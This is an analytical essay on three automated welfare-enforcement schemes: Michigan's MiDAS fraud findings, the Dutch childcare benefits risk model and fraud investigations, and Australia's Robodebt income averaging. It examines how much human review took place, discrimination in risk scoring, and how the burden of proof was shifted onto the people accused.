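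Mendyk conceded that she had reported the wrong amount but said it was a mistake. In 2017, during bankruptcy proceedings, she signed a settlement admitting fraud and agreed to pay $6,793.70. The agency had earlier demanded $32,748, including a $22,702 penalty, and had collected $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and wages. The penalty depended on whether she had made a mistake or lied, and the log contains no sign that anyone considered which she had done.

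Cahoo drew benefits in the first half of 2013, and her former employer, Randstad, told the agency that she had quit. An examiner with the username "robinson12" reviewed the file and opened a fraud case on 2 May 2014. MiDAS posted the questionnaire to her online account, and she did not answer it. More than a year later, on 27 May 2015, the agency found fraud because she had not replied, and demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380.

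Kevin Smith, the agency's witness on Cahoo's file, testified that a claims examiner had taken the actions that led to the decision. However, he had not seen the log for her misrepresentation case, which showed that "batch" had carried out some of the stages. The agency had to decide whether Cahoo had left her job voluntarily and whether she had deliberately concealed it. An examiner may have decided the first question and the software the second. Lawson's descriptions of Smith's evidence don't settle this. In one ruling he wrote that Smith had found examiners involved in the fraud decision, and in another, signed a day later, that Smith had found them involved in the overpayment decision.

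Like Mendyk, Cahoo was an imperfect witness. Someone had checked her online account 22 times between the questionnaire and the fraud finding, and she admitted deleting the agency's emails. The agency overturned the finding in February 2017.

The log for Cole's two cases resembles Mendyk's. Employees opened both cases, and "batch" moved each from "pending adjudication" to "issue closed" within seconds. Smith, who also testified about Cole's file, offered no opinion on how much of the decision-making the software had done.

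Pak's case shows the limits of this kind of evidence. In September 2012, before MiDAS existed, he filled in three of the agency's questionnaires by hand. He ignored two more that arrived in October, apparently thinking they were duplicates. On 29 December 2014 an employee typed his old answers into MiDAS and opened the cases. About four hours later, "batch" moved them from "pending adjudication" to "issue closed". Another employee, Mandy Brickel, testified that she saw no sign of auto-adjudication, which Lawson called remarkable in December 2020. A third, Pamela Sagady, swore that she had decided the cases herself. She added that Pak had not responded to the questions and that she would have considered any answers, but he had answered three of the five forms.

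In March 2021 Lawson dismissed Pak's claim in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, ruling that the older forms had explained the accusation adequately and that employees had done everything except move the cases between stages. The word "batch" did not by itself show that Pak had been denied a fair hearing. This limit is reasonable, because "batch" proves that the software moved a case, but an examiner could have decided it beforehand. The inference that no examiner did is stronger in Mendyk's case, where the claimant had given no answer for an examiner to consider and the agency relied on a witness who had reviewed the file afterwards.

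Lawson did not need to settle the point for the plaintiffs who had not replied, because even if employees had taken part at every step, they had applied rules that required a finding of fraud. The dispute over "batch" matters more for deciding whether the review in these cases was absent or nominal.

### CSG's advice and the cost of disagreeing

CSG had recommended a less automatic system than the one Michigan built. In a report on the agency's fraud work, it proposed that MiDAS recommend a decision and an examiner make it. The examiner could go ahead with the recommended decision, but if the examiner wanted to decide otherwise, the case would go on hold until a manager approved.

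In the same report, CSG advised the agency to reverse its culture of reluctance to find fraud. It suggested offering fewer questionnaire answers that led to innocent findings, such as one about mistakes, and stressing that the agency could find fraud without a reply. It also proposed estimating overpayments by spreading wages when neither the employer nor the claimant supplied credible figures.

Some of CSG's advice would have helped claimants. It recommended a title that made clear the form concerned fraud, bold text about the employer's evidence, figures for the possible overpayment and penalties, and wording that didn't suggest replying was voluntary. The agency's new form left out all of this and dropped the old form's warning that failing to reply would lead to a fraud finding. It also replaced handwritten answers, which an employee had to read, with multiple-choice answers that could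 go straight into the logic tree.

CSG's position was also inconsistent. It recommended that an examiner should decide, but it helped the state write a request for proposals that required a system able to "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention" and to issue decisions when people had not replied. Lawson treated this as evidence that CSG had contributed to the automatic findings.

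It is unclear whether the agency adopted the rule about managers. Corey's manager approved a finding of fraud against Davison that followed the logic tree, so managers did not review only disagreements with it. The proposal would have put an examiner in every case but could still have produced little substantive review.

Under the rule, an examiner would need a manager's approval to disagree with the software, whether to clear someone it had marked as fraudulent or to accuse someone it had cleared. Michigan's logic tree recommended fraud whenever a claimant did not reply, so in those cases the examiner could accuse the person without approval but needed it to clear them.

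In an invented example, the software recommends fraud findings in 100 such cases, and 40 of the people are innocent. An examiner reads the files and recognises 30 of the 40. If the examiner can decide alone, the agency clears those 30 and wrongly accuses 10. If each override instead requires writing a justification and waiting for a manager's approval, the examiner, who has other cases to finish, pursues 20 of the 30, and the manager approves 15. The agency now wrongly accuses 25 people, although the examiner recognised the same 30 as innocent.

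An examiner in this example can believe that the recommendation is wrong and still follow it, because agreeing takes less time and attracts no scrutiny. This differs from automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output when other evidence should raise doubt. Training examiners to be more sceptical would not remove the extra time and scrutiny involved in overriding a recommendation. CSG's advice about culture would probably have made overrides harder, since the managers approving them would also have been responsible for making staff less reluctant to find fraud.

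Checking overrides is useful because examiners can be careless or inconsistent, and a record of their disagreements with the system could help an agency find a faulty rule. But CSG's proposal would have checked only those disagreements. An examiner would have had to persuade a manager before clearing a claimant, rightly or wrongly, but could have confirmed a mistaken fraud finding against someone who had not responded without further review. Managers could instead have reviewed a random sample of both agreements and disagreements, and required examiners to record the evidence of intent whenever they found fraud.

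## The Dutch benefits office: risk scores, fraud teams and caseworkers' checks

The Dutch risk classification model selected applications for caseworkers to check. It did not decide whether a family was entitled to childcare benefit, whereas Michigan's software could find someone guilty of fraud. Families also came under suspicion when CAF, the Tax Administration's team against organised abuse, investigated the childminding agency or day-care centre they used. Those parents could lose their benefit regardless of how the model scored their applications.

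By either route, a caseworker asked the parents for documents and applied the same strict rules, so it is easy to blame the model for things that officials did without it. The office also chose cases in other ways, such as checking applications for unusually large benefits.

### How the model chose cases

Each month, the benefits office prepared draft decisions on what to pay each family. From April 2013 to November 2019, staff ran the drafts for childcare benefit and rent benefit separately through the model before paying. They wanted to catch mistakes early, so that families would not have to repay large sums after the year ended.

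The model used several dozen indicators to compare each application with earlier ones that caseworkers had judged correct or incorrect. For childcare benefit, these included the parent's income, age and benefit debts, whether they had a partner, and the distance between home and the childcare. The Ministerie van Financiën gave the example that if families living more than 10 kilometres from their childcare had made more errors in the past, the model raised the scores of new applicants who lived that far away. It also gave high scores to parents who paid only a small contribution of their own, because caseworkers had often found errors in such applications.

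The indicators affected one another. For example, the model combined the number of residents at an address with the number of children, because two registered residents might be a single parent and a child, or two adults with no child living there, which would be odd for a childcare claim. The Ministerie van Financiën said these interactions make it impossible to work out how much any one indicator added to the scores over the years. The model relied on correlations, and staff did not first establish whether a characteristic caused errors.

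Most of the first training examples were applications that staff had already checked by hand. Staff later added the results of cases selected by the model and others they had picked at random. The random cases were useful because a model trained only on its own selections gets no information about errors in other applications. But they could not correct caseworkers' mistakes, because the caseworkers' conclusions served as the right answers. If the office misfiled a parent's contract and a caseworker therefore stopped the benefit, that case could become a training example of an incorrect application, which would raise the scores of similar applications.

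It is less clear how many cases the model sent to caseworkers. An employee told the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the data protection regulator, that they received the 100 highest-scoring applications each month, but the benefits office said that caseworkers in principle checked every application scoring above 0.8 and then the highest-scoring ones below that. The figure of 100 cannot hold for the whole period, because caseworkers handled 26,054 childcare cases from the model between 2014 and 2019, or about 370 a month, according to the benefits office's *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, published in January 2024. The monthly number depended on how many caseworkers were free. Staff also left out applications in which nothing had changed or which they had checked recently, so a high score did not always lead to a check.

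### Nationality and the people the model selected

One indicator recorded whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. People with both Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch, and the model did not distinguish between other nationalities. The Ministerie van Financiën said it included this indicator because of the fraud involving people from Bulgaria and because, in employees' experience, applicants without Dutch nationality sometimes struggled with the forms and made more mistakes. The second reason would have been a good one for offering these applicants help, but a higher score made them more likely to face a check.

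The Tax Administration said it had used the indicator since 2013, but the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens could document it only from March 2016 because the office had no records of earlier training. Staff removed the indicator from the childcare model in October 2018, when it no longer helped to predict errors.

Nationality is somewhat relevant to entitlement because foreign nationals must be living in the Netherlands lawfully, but the indicator did not show whether they were. The regulator said the office could have used an indicator that grouped Dutch citizens with EU citizens registered in a Dutch municipality and other foreigners with a valid residence permit. The regulator concluded that the office had discriminated by nationality, but that the evidence did not establish racial discrimination.

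Amnesty International called the practice racial profiling. It argued that nationality is part of what defines an ethnic group, and that the indicator reflected an assumption that some groups were more prone to fraud. The government replied that considering citizenship was not the same as using nationality as a risk factor. This defence is weak, because two applicants who differed only in whether they were Dutch could get different scores. The regulator agreed with Amnesty that this was a disadvantage but disagreed about its legal category, because it found neither an intention to distinguish by race nor a foreseeable effect of doing so.

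In April 2022 the government published *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, which compares the people caseworkers checked because of the model with everyone receiving the benefit. Its figures for childcare benefit cover 2015 to 2019.

| Characteristic | Selected by the model | All recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Without Dutch nationality | 21% | 4% |
| Applicant's average annual income | €14,948 | €38,485 |
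| With a partner | 23% | 86% |
| Median time since activation of citizen service number | 2 years | 28 years |

The model selected people without Dutch nationality at roughly six times the rate of Dutch citizens, and single parents at about 20 times the rate of parents with a partner.

The nationality indicator cannot explain all of this. Officials also looked at the 1,000 highest childcare scores from one month in 2019, after staff had removed the indicator. About 21 percent of those applicants lacked Dutch nationality, compared with 4.5 percent of the rest. Most were single parents on low incomes. The model had also used the time since a person's citizen service number became active, which staff included as an estimate of time in the country. This could separate recent immigrants from people born in the Netherlands without using nationality. One month is limited evidence, but removing the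 indicator seems to have done little to change who scored highest.

As part of its explanation, the government said that people on low incomes receive the largest benefits and therefore risk the largest repayments. This is less convincing because staff trained the model to predict whether there was an error, not how large it was.

### What caseworkers saw and did

The finance ministry stated that caseworkers knew neither the score nor the reason for a selection. This partly matches earlier reports by Amnesty International and the regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, that caseworkers could not see why an application had scored high. The three accounts are not independent, because Amnesty cited the regulator, which had relied on written statements from the Tax Administration. The Tax Administration also stood to gain from the claim, since caseworkers who knew nothing about the score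 could not have been prejudiced by it.

The claim is probably true of the monthly selection, but the office's computer system recorded the model's cases under the heading "high risk", so caseworkers may have known that a case was suspect without knowing why. A separate screening team, which assessed reports of abuse, also attached risk scores to its assessments. According to *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, the team could share these with the intensive supervision teams, whose caseworkers also handled the model's selections. Some caseworkers may therefore have seen scores for people who came to their attention through a report of abuse.

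A caseworker checked whether the parents worked enough hours, paid their own contribution and used a registered childcare provider. The caseworker could ask for a few documents or for full evidence covering a longer period. The check sometimes took several months, and new applicants received nothing until it was over. Families already receiving the benefit kept getting the old amount but had to wait for any increase they had requested. Amnesty wrote that selection immediately suspended a family's benefits, but the passage it cites from the regulator's report describes only a delay in paying the new amount.

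Caseworkers stopped the benefit in 39 percent of the childcare cases, reduced it in 24 percent, left it unchanged in 30 percent and raised it in 7 percent. More than a third of these checks therefore ended without a cut, which suggests that caseworkers did not simply confirm the computer's risk assessments. But the other 63 percent does not measure how often the model was right. Caseworkers sent 18,306 letters asking for information and received no documents in 43 percent of those cases. When a benefit was stopped for this reason, the application may still have been correct.

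The law required the office to send a reminder and wait for its deadline to pass before stopping a benefit because of missing papers. The office's own study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), examined a sample of 600 childcare cases from the model. In these cases, 221 parents had not replied fully to a letter, and caseworkers had sent reminders to only 71 of them. Some teams had stopped the benefit at the same time as they sent the reminder. Caseworkers had telephoned the parents or someone else, such as the childcare provider, in 96 of the 600 cases.

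Staff drew equal numbers of cases from several groups with different outcomes, so these proportions do not apply exactly to all 26,054 cases. But they show that caseworkers often skipped a simple step that could have produced the missing evidence. If a parent had never seen the first letter, a caseworker's check could end in a default decision, much as MiDAS's automatic process did.

### CAF investigations and the CAF 11 case

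CAF looked for "facilitators", its term for people who organised fraud through other people's benefit claims. It might act on a report from the police, the municipal health service or another part of the Tax Administration. For example, a childminder's hours might not add up, or someone might have used one internet address to log in to the benefits website with many people's details. These were reasonable grounds for investigating a childcare provider, but CAF could learn little from them about whether a particular parent had used and paid for care.

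The benefits office then gathered data on everyone connected with the report, including their income, bank accounts, family ties and nationalities. Staff believed that a shared nationality or close family ties within the group could be a sign of organised abuse. They summarised the data in a document called a quick scan and decided what to do at a fortnightly meeting. They had no fixed policy for deciding and relied mainly on their own experience.

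The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens read the minutes of these meetings for March 2018 to April 2019 and found no sign that nationality had influenced the decisions. But staff only began taking minutes in 2018, five years after CAF was set up, so the minutes cannot show what happened in earlier cases.

The best known of those is CAF 11, an investigation of a childminding agency in Eindhoven. In 2014 officials stopped the childcare benefit of the agency's clients and required them to prove they were entitled to it. The National Ombudsman examined the treatment of 232 families and concluded in 2017 that it had been disproportionately harsh. Officials had stopped paying the clients because they suspected the agency. They could have continued the payments while checking each family's contract and bank statements, and stopped paying only the claims that turned out to be false.

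Parents who asked what was wrong with their papers often got no answer. Amnesty International presented this silence as a consequence of a high risk score, but one of its sources is the Ombudsman's report on the 232 families, who had come under suspicion because of their childminding agency. Their experience is evidence about CAF and how the office treated parents generally, but not about what the model did.

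In 2016 the agency found that the Tax Administration was keeping parents' second nationalities in a spreadsheet. It complained to the regulator, as did a day-care centre in Almere where half the parents had lost their benefit. Nextens reported that almost all of those parents had a foreign background. The Tax Administration told the regulator in July 2017 that it held no data on the second nationalities of Dutch applicants. Nearly two years later, the director of the benefits office admitted that its earlier answers had been wrong or incomplete.

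On at least two occasions, officials searched for everyone of a particular nationality. Early in 2014 they learned that someone had filed tax returns containing false claims for charitable donations on behalf of between 120 and 150 people, using an internet address linked to a Ghanaian institution in Amsterdam. In response, they retrieved data on all 6,047 childcare benefit applicants with Ghanaian nationality. Their own quick scan found no clear link between nationality and abuse. The Tax Administration said it had taken the matter no further, but the regulator could not confirm this.

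The following month, two identity numbers from an old fraud case became active again, and officials retrieved data on 363 Bulgarian applicants. They decided to send letters to the 246 they considered risky. The regulator judged both searches to be extremely improper. Officials had chosen nationality as the search term themselves, without relying on a statistical model.

The two routes were partly connected. In December 2021 the Ministerie van Financiën told parliament that officials had not used the model when selecting parents for checks after a CAF investigation. But the Tax Administration had already told the regulator that CAF sometimes looked up risk scores to see whether a report involved many high-scoring applications. According to the government's analysis of April 2022, the screening team, which attached scores to its assessments, had also been involved in starting CAF investigations.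 High scores may therefore have strengthened suspicions that began elsewhere. The accountancy firm PwC concluded in 2023 that sharing scores in this way had not directly led the office to reduce or stop benefits, but that finding does not settle whether it made some investigations more likely.

### The fraud register and repeated checks

The Tax Administration recorded possible fraud in a register called the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), where a suspicion about a parent could remain for years. It shut the register down in February 2020. In income tax, an entry could lead officials to look more closely at someone's tax returns. In the benefits office, staff at a fraud desk decided by hand which reports to enter, and an entry was often the starting point for assessing a person's claims.

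An entry did not mean that anyone had established fraud. Divisions of the Tax Administration followed different procedures for adding or updating entries. As a result, caseworkers could not tell who had entered a suspicion, changed it or acted on it, according to *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems*, a 2025 safety-engineering analysis of the scandal by Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe.

Benefits staff also placed about half the people in the register on a supervision list. The finance ministry could not explain why staff had listed some people and not others. Every new application or change from a person on the list went to a caseworker, and people stayed on the list for 4.8 years on average.

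Repeated checks are risky even if each one is fairly reliable. Suppose a listed parent reports two changes a year for five years, and each time has a 10 percent chance of losing the benefit because a document goes missing. If the checks are independent, the chance of getting through all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. The parent will more likely than not lose the benefit at least once without having done anything wrong. (The 10 percent is invented for illustration.)

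The results of these checks also went back into the model. FSV was not automatically connected to it, but staff used cases from FSV's predecessor to build the model in 2013 and later trained it on caseworkers' conclusions about people on the supervision list. Enbergs and colleagues call this a runaway feedback loop, in which a process amplifies its own effects. A listing led to more checks, and any wrong conclusions from those checks could raise the scores of similar applicants.

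Debt collection staff could also misread the records. A box marked "1x1" meant a case needed further assessment, but employees at the national collection centre thought it meant proven fraud and refused the people concerned a personal payment plan. Enbergs and colleagues describe these cases as faulty tax returns, but their source is a PwC study of FSV in the benefits office. The example is therefore poor evidence of how the FSV register worked in income tax.

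Parents could face repeated checks without being in the register. After an ordinary check, a caseworker could mark a person for "different treatment", which sent all later changes to a caseworker. The instructions did not make clear when to do this. In the office's 2024 sample, caseworkers had added the mark in 233 of the 600 childcare cases from the model and in 186 of 600 cases that the office had selected because the benefit was large. They asked for new evidence afterwards in only seven of the 233 cases.

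The office checked the 20,022 childcare applicants whom the model selected and added 521 of them, or under 3 percent, to the supervision list. Most people on the list must have been added because of other suspicions, unless the list was short.

### How much of the harm came from the model

Amnesty described the model as a "small but important" part of the scandal. The finance ministry put most of the blame on how strictly the law was applied once a caseworker had opened a file. A small error could then lead to the loss of the whole benefit.

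The number of victims supports the ministry's emphasis. The model selected 20,022 childcare applicants between 2014 and 2019. By the time the office published its figures in January 2024, the government had recognised 4,451 of them as victims, at least provisionally. According to Amnesty International, it had already compensated 19,000 parents by mid-2021. Even if it recognised nobody else after that, people selected by the model would make up less than a quarter of the victims.

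This limit is only rough because the records for 2013 are incomplete and the count leaves out anyone officials investigated partly because of a score. The count may also overstate the model's role, since a different check could have harmed a parent the model selected. The office's figures do not show how many of the other victims came through CAF.

The office used the same kind of model for rent benefit as for childcare benefit, and caseworkers reduced or stopped the two benefits about equally often. The average reduction was €896 for rent benefit and €4,488 for childcare benefit. These were nearly the same share of the original benefit, at 43 and 45 percent, but childcare benefit was worth almost five times as much. A family's financial loss depended heavily on the size of the benefit and the rules for withdrawing it, neither of which the model set.

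The benefits office went further in *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling*. It found no sign that caseworkers had treated the model's cases more harshly than those from other checks. In the model's cases, they had telephoned somewhat more often and sent more reminders. Two outside professors reviewed the method and results.

But in this study, staff compared only the steps that caseworkers had taken and did not assess whether the decisions were right. They also selected equal numbers of cases with each outcome, so the sample cannot show whether benefits were stopped more often in cases the model selected. The comparison group for rent benefit proved unsuitable, because caseworkers had asked for information in only 12 of its 600 cases. For childcare, the study suggests that caseworkers followed a similar procedure for cases selected by the model and cases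 selected for the size of the benefit. That procedure could still have been unfair if people in both groups lost benefits without a reminder.

The study also leaves out the model's most important effect, which was on who had to undergo a check at all. A parent's expected loss can be written as:

**Expected loss** = chance of a check × chance that the check leads to a cut × size of the cut

The model changed the first term by greatly increasing the chance of a check for single parents, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality. Officials set the rules that made the other two terms so large. A parliamentary inquiry in 2024 criticised the office for failing to correct the model for bias, and concluded that its use had led to unequal treatment and stigma. These are harms in themselves, including for parents who kept their benefit after an anxious wait.

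The evidence suggests that policy caused more of the financial damage than the model did. If the office had chosen the same number of families at random, the checks would have been spread more evenly, but families with a missing document would still have faced the same rules. CAF 11 is the clearest evidence that officials could do this kind of damage without the model. With milder rules and proper reminders, the model would still have discriminated, but most families with high scores would have faced only some paperwork and a delayed payment.

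## How the accused came to carry the burden of proof

The party with the burden of proof loses when the evidence is missing or inconclusive. An agency that demands money back ordinarily carries that burden. Under Australia's Social Security Act, for example, a payment was a debt "if, and only if" the Act expressly made it one, such as when the person had not been entitled to the money. In all three schemes, the agencies moved the burden onto the people they accused. In the Netherlands, a family could lose its benefit over a missing document because it had to prove its claim.

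Reversing the burden of proof changes a reviewing officer's job. An officer who has to establish a debt must check whether the payslips, declarations and employer's records prove it, and must drop the case if they don't. When the burden is reversed, the officer only asks whether the person has disproved the debt. If the person hasn't replied, the officer has nothing to weigh, so a careful officer with plenty of time would reach the same result as a careless one.

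Failing to reply to a letter is weak evidence that a person owes money. Suppose an agency writes to 100 people, 30 of whom owe money, and 60 do not reply. (The 30 is invented, but about 60 per cent of people in Australia's 2015 pilots did not make contact.) If those who owe money are just as likely to reply as the others, 18 of the 60 owe something and 42 owe nothing, but a default decision gives all 60 a debt.

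Most debts based on silence can be wrong even if people who owe money reply less often, as they may well do. If 24 of the 30 people who owe money stay silent, and so do 36 of the 70 who don't, the agency raises 60 debts and is wrong about 36 of them. An officer instructed to treat silence as proof would approve all 60.

### Old addresses and old payslips

Many of the former recipients the Australian department wrote to had moved or no longer checked for messages from Centrelink. According to the overview in Tasmanian Times, only about 40 per cent had made contact in the pilots, and the Royal Commission concluded that the department could then have expected the online system to raise averaged debts against most people.

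By 27 January 2017, 76 per cent of those who had been through the online system (99,404 people) had debts calculated by averaging. Recipients had explained the discrepancy in about another 20 per cent of online cases. If the two figures cover the same cases, only about one case in 25 ended in a debt that the department had calculated without averaging.

People who did reply needed evidence of their earnings from up to five years earlier. When the scheme began, the department's website told recipients they needed to keep payslips for only six months. Some former employers had closed or would not help. Some recipients did not want to approach an employer they had fallen out with, or to reveal that they had been on benefits.

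Officials could have foreseen this. SBS reported that a Mr Brown told the Royal Commission the proposal had worried him "almost immediately" because people would have to prove what they had earned years earlier. The Commission also heard that Centrelink had refused to review debts without payslips or bank statements, and that some people had felt pressure to borrow or draw on their retirement savings to pay, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* by Amy Schneider of Economic Justice Australia, a group of community legal centres.

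The department's letters also made replying sound compulsory, with phrases such as "You need to tell us", but the department had not issued them under any of its legal powers to demand information. One ground for the 10 per cent penalty was that a person had failed to provide income information when social security law required it. Ignoring these letters did not meet that ground, because people had no legal obligation to answer them, yet the department instructed officers to add the penalty when people did not respond.

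### An officer's review of Deanna Amato's case

An officer handled Deanna Amato's case, and her lawyers and the government agreed on what the officer did. Their account, in the Australian Government Solicitor's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019), covers the version of Robodebt that the department introduced in February 2017, after the first public outcry.

If a recipient did not respond within 28 days, an officer averaged the tax figure. If this produced a debt of more than A$50, the officer searched the department's records for anything that might explain the discrepancy, such as earnings staff had already verified. The officer then had to make two genuine attempts to reach the person by phone. If nobody answered, the officer was to treat the averaged income as accurate enough to establish a debt.

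The instructions barred officers from using the fortnightly income a person had originally declared unless they could verify it in a conversation with that person, but allowed them to use the averaged tax figure without that check. In many cases, this restriction would have excluded the only evidence on file of what the person had earned each fortnight.

Amato worked for a café company throughout the 2011–12 financial year and began receiving Austudy, a benefit for students, in 2012. She had declared her pay for the fortnights in question. In September 2017 the department sent a registered letter to a house she had left about three years earlier. She had stopped receiving benefits before she moved, so she had no duty to report her new address. The postal service confirmed that it had delivered the letter, which was enough for the department to assign an officer. A second registered letter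 came back, but the department sent at least six more letters to the same address over the following year.

On 27 and 28 February 2018 an officer phoned Amato and left messages. According to Victoria Legal Aid's *Written Submissions of the Applicant* (2019), nothing in the call records suggests that the messages mentioned a debt. After the second call the officer wrote: "Because customer failed to answer both attempts, match data will be applied". The debt decision followed less than an hour later.

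The officer entered Amato's earnings of A$24,811, and the software spread them over 366 days. This gave her an income of A$949.05 a fortnight and a debt of A$2,924.28, to which the officer added a penalty of A$291.10. The debt was larger than the A$2,882.20 in Austudy that the department had paid her over the period, and it included a fortnight for which she had received nothing.

The officer had marked the checks as complete. Those checks should have included her payment history, which would have revealed the unpaid fortnight. The officer either did not look closely or did not compare the debt with the payments. But a more careful officer following the same instructions would still have raised a debt of about A$2,500.

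Amato found out about the debt in January 2019, when her accountant told her that the government had taken her tax refund of A$1,709.87. She phoned the department, and an officer reviewed the debt in a quality check. The officer found the unpaid fortnight and reduced the debt to A$2,504.42, but left the averaging in place.

Amato went to court in June 2019. The following month the department used its legal powers to request records from her employer and her bank. The employer replied within a week. On the actual figures, the department had overpaid her by A$1.48 in one fortnight and underpaid her by A$3.81 in another. It also owed her A$482.83 for the fortnight it had never paid. Her lawyers calculated that the department owed her a net A$485.16, but it told her only that it was waiving a A$1.48 debt. "Centrelink will make you jump through hoops to prove your innocence," she said in The New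 Daily's *Centrelink clears robo-debt in legal case* (2019).

### Why averaged income could not prove a debt

In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, whose legal advice is the most authoritative the Australian government receives, concluded that averaged tax data alone could not establish that a debt existed or how large it was. The department also needed evidence that the person had earned the same amount each fortnight over exactly the period the employer had reported. It could therefore still use averaging for, say, someone on a fixed salary whose employment dates it had confirmed.

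The government then settled Amato's case, and in November 2019 Justice Davies of the Federal Court made orders that both sides had agreed to. The court said there had been "no probative material" showing that the averaged figure matched Amato's actual income. The finding that she had been overpaid was therefore "not open on the material before the decision-maker", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The government also conceded that the penalty and the seizure of her tax refund were unlawful, according to The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court*.

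Her lawyers had argued that the scheme reversed the burden of proof without authority in the Act. They pointed out that the Act gave the department ample powers to obtain wage records, and allowed it to spread income over longer periods only in particular circumstances, none of which applied to her. The orders rested on the narrower point that the evidence was insufficient. Because the government had conceded, the judge did not have to decide the arguments about the burden.

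In practice the narrower point has much the same effect. Amato's failure to answer the phone gave the officer no evidence of her pay in April 2012. If averaged income cannot prove a debt against someone who replies, it is no more accurate for someone who does not. Some tribunal members had already reached similar conclusions about averaging.

The ruling also implies that adding an officer to every online case would not have made the debts lawful if averaged income was the only evidence the officers had. Amato's lawyers cited older decisions that an official must determine that a debt exists before the government can demand it. In her case an officer had made that decision, but without evidence that could support it.

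The government changed its practice for everyone, not only Amato. Pro Bono Australia reported that Centrelink, in an email of 19 November 2019, limited new debts to overpayments calculated from actual earnings in the relevant fortnights.

### Michigan's unanswered questions

Michigan's agency went further by treating silence as proof of both an overpayment and intent to deceive. Claimants had only 10 or 14 days to reply. Federal rules required an employee hired under a merit system to establish the facts and decide eligibility. But if a claimant did not reply, the logic trees settled the question of intent, leaving that employee nothing to investigate on that point.

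Many of the people MiDAS accused no longer had a reason to watch for messages. Cahoo had stopped drawing benefits about ten months before the agency posted its questionnaire to her online account. She said the email telling her to check the account was generic and didn't suggest the matter was important. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan recorded that Mendyk's questionnaire and fraud findings went to an address she had left. Several later letters came back as undeliverable. The agency reconsidered her case in October 2016 and mailed her the result, which also came back.

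Cole said she learned of the accusations only when a paper statement of her debt arrived in about the summer of 2016, more than a year after the second finding. Davison's first sign was the loss of her federal tax refund. The agency could reasonably hold some claimants partly responsible for missing a message, since Mendyk accepted that she should have kept her address up to date and Cahoo had agreed to check her account. But missing a message was not evidence that they had lied about their wages or why they left a job, which the agency had to prove.

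Reading the questionnaire did not necessarily help, because the agency left out the facts behind its suspicion. In Cole's first case, the agency apparently suspected that she had failed to report holiday pay for one week in March 2014, but the form it sent seven months later did not give claimants that sort of detail. Without it, she would have had to defend her whole claim against an unknown charge instead of checking one payslip.

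The penalties made a missed message very expensive. On a first finding of fraud, someone the agency had overpaid by $499 owed that amount plus a $998 penalty, or $1,497 in total. If the overpayment was $500, the penalty rose to $2,000 and the total to $2,500. For an honest mistake, the person would have repaid only the overpayment.

The notices explained the 30-day limit for appeals, but not that the agency could accept a late appeal for good cause. A person who discovered the debt when a tax refund disappeared would probably have concluded that it was too late to object. The size of the debts may also have led people to settle. Cole admitted fraud during bankruptcy proceedings in March 2017, and Mendyk did the same two weeks later. The admissions count against them, but both women faced demands made up mostly of penalties, so agreeing may have looked safer than continuing to dispute them.

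### The Dutch all-or-nothing rule

The Dutch parents' position was somewhat different because they had applied for money that the state paid in advance, and applicants are normally asked to show that they qualify. The benefits office made this unreasonably difficult by asking for more evidence without saying what was wrong with the evidence it had. A parent whose childcare contract lacked a signature could send the same contract again and fail a second time.

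The amount reclaimed bore little relation to the size of the mistake. Amnesty International reported that the state paid up to 96 percent of childcare costs for low-income families and 33.3 percent for high-income families. Parents had to pay the rest, and if they paid any of it late or not at all, the office could reclaim the entire benefit.

In this example, two families each have childcare costs of €15,000 a year and pay €100 too little of their own contribution. The example leaves out details such as limits on the hourly rate.

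| | Low-income family | High-income family |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit received | €14,400 | €4,995 |
| Own contribution due | €600 | €10,005 |
| Own contribution paid | €500 | €9,905 |
| Repayment under the all-or-nothing rule | €14,400 | €4,995 |
| Repayment in proportion to the shortfall | €96 | €33 |

The proportional figure is the benefit each family received for the €100 of childcare it did not pay for. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the low-income family must repay 150 times that amount. It also owes almost three times as much as the richer family for the same €100 mistake, because it received a larger benefit.

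Even with a complete file, a caseworker who saw that the family had used the childcare and paid almost all its share could not demand only €96, because the office's strict reading of the law did not allow it. The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, later changed its position on that reading.

Officials could also label a parent's conduct as "intent or gross negligence". According to Amnesty International, the office applied this label automatically to a parent it had marked as a fraudster if the parent had received more than €10,000 in benefits in a year or had to repay more than €3,000. Nobody checked what the parent had intended. A family with several children in day care could easily receive more than €10,000.

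If the office had marked both families in the example as fraudsters, both would have received the label. The low-income family would have crossed both thresholds, and the high-income family only the one for repayments. Neither amount is evidence of whether a parent meant to cheat. The €3,000 threshold was especially unfair because, under the all-or-nothing rule, a €33 mistake could lead to a demand for €4,995.

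Parents with the label could not repay in instalments. Over two years, the low-income family's €14,400 would have come to €600 a month, which would already have been very hard to find, but the office wanted it all at once. It used the €3,000 threshold to process thousands of requests for payment plans more quickly.

A parliamentary committee that investigated the Dutch childcare benefits scandal concluded in December 2020 that officials rarely looked at individual situations, even when a mistake was purely administrative. According to DutchNews.nl's *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020), the committee said the finance ministry ran childcare benefit as a "mass process".

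### Do recipients hold the best evidence?

The agencies had a reasonable argument for asking the people concerned for evidence. A worker usually knows when a job ended, and a parent can find a childcare contract more easily than an official can. In Michigan, only claimants knew what they had been thinking when they filled in a form. The Australian departments maintained that averaging was a last resort, which used the best available evidence when a recipient had not taken the opportunity to provide better evidence.

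The Department of Human Services averaged the income of people who did not respond to its letters, and also of people who went online and confirmed their annual earnings, as the letters had asked them to. In November 2019 it was still wrongly describing those affected as a small group, "limited to those who did not respond at all", according to The Canberra Times' *Government received legal advice before robodebt backflip*.

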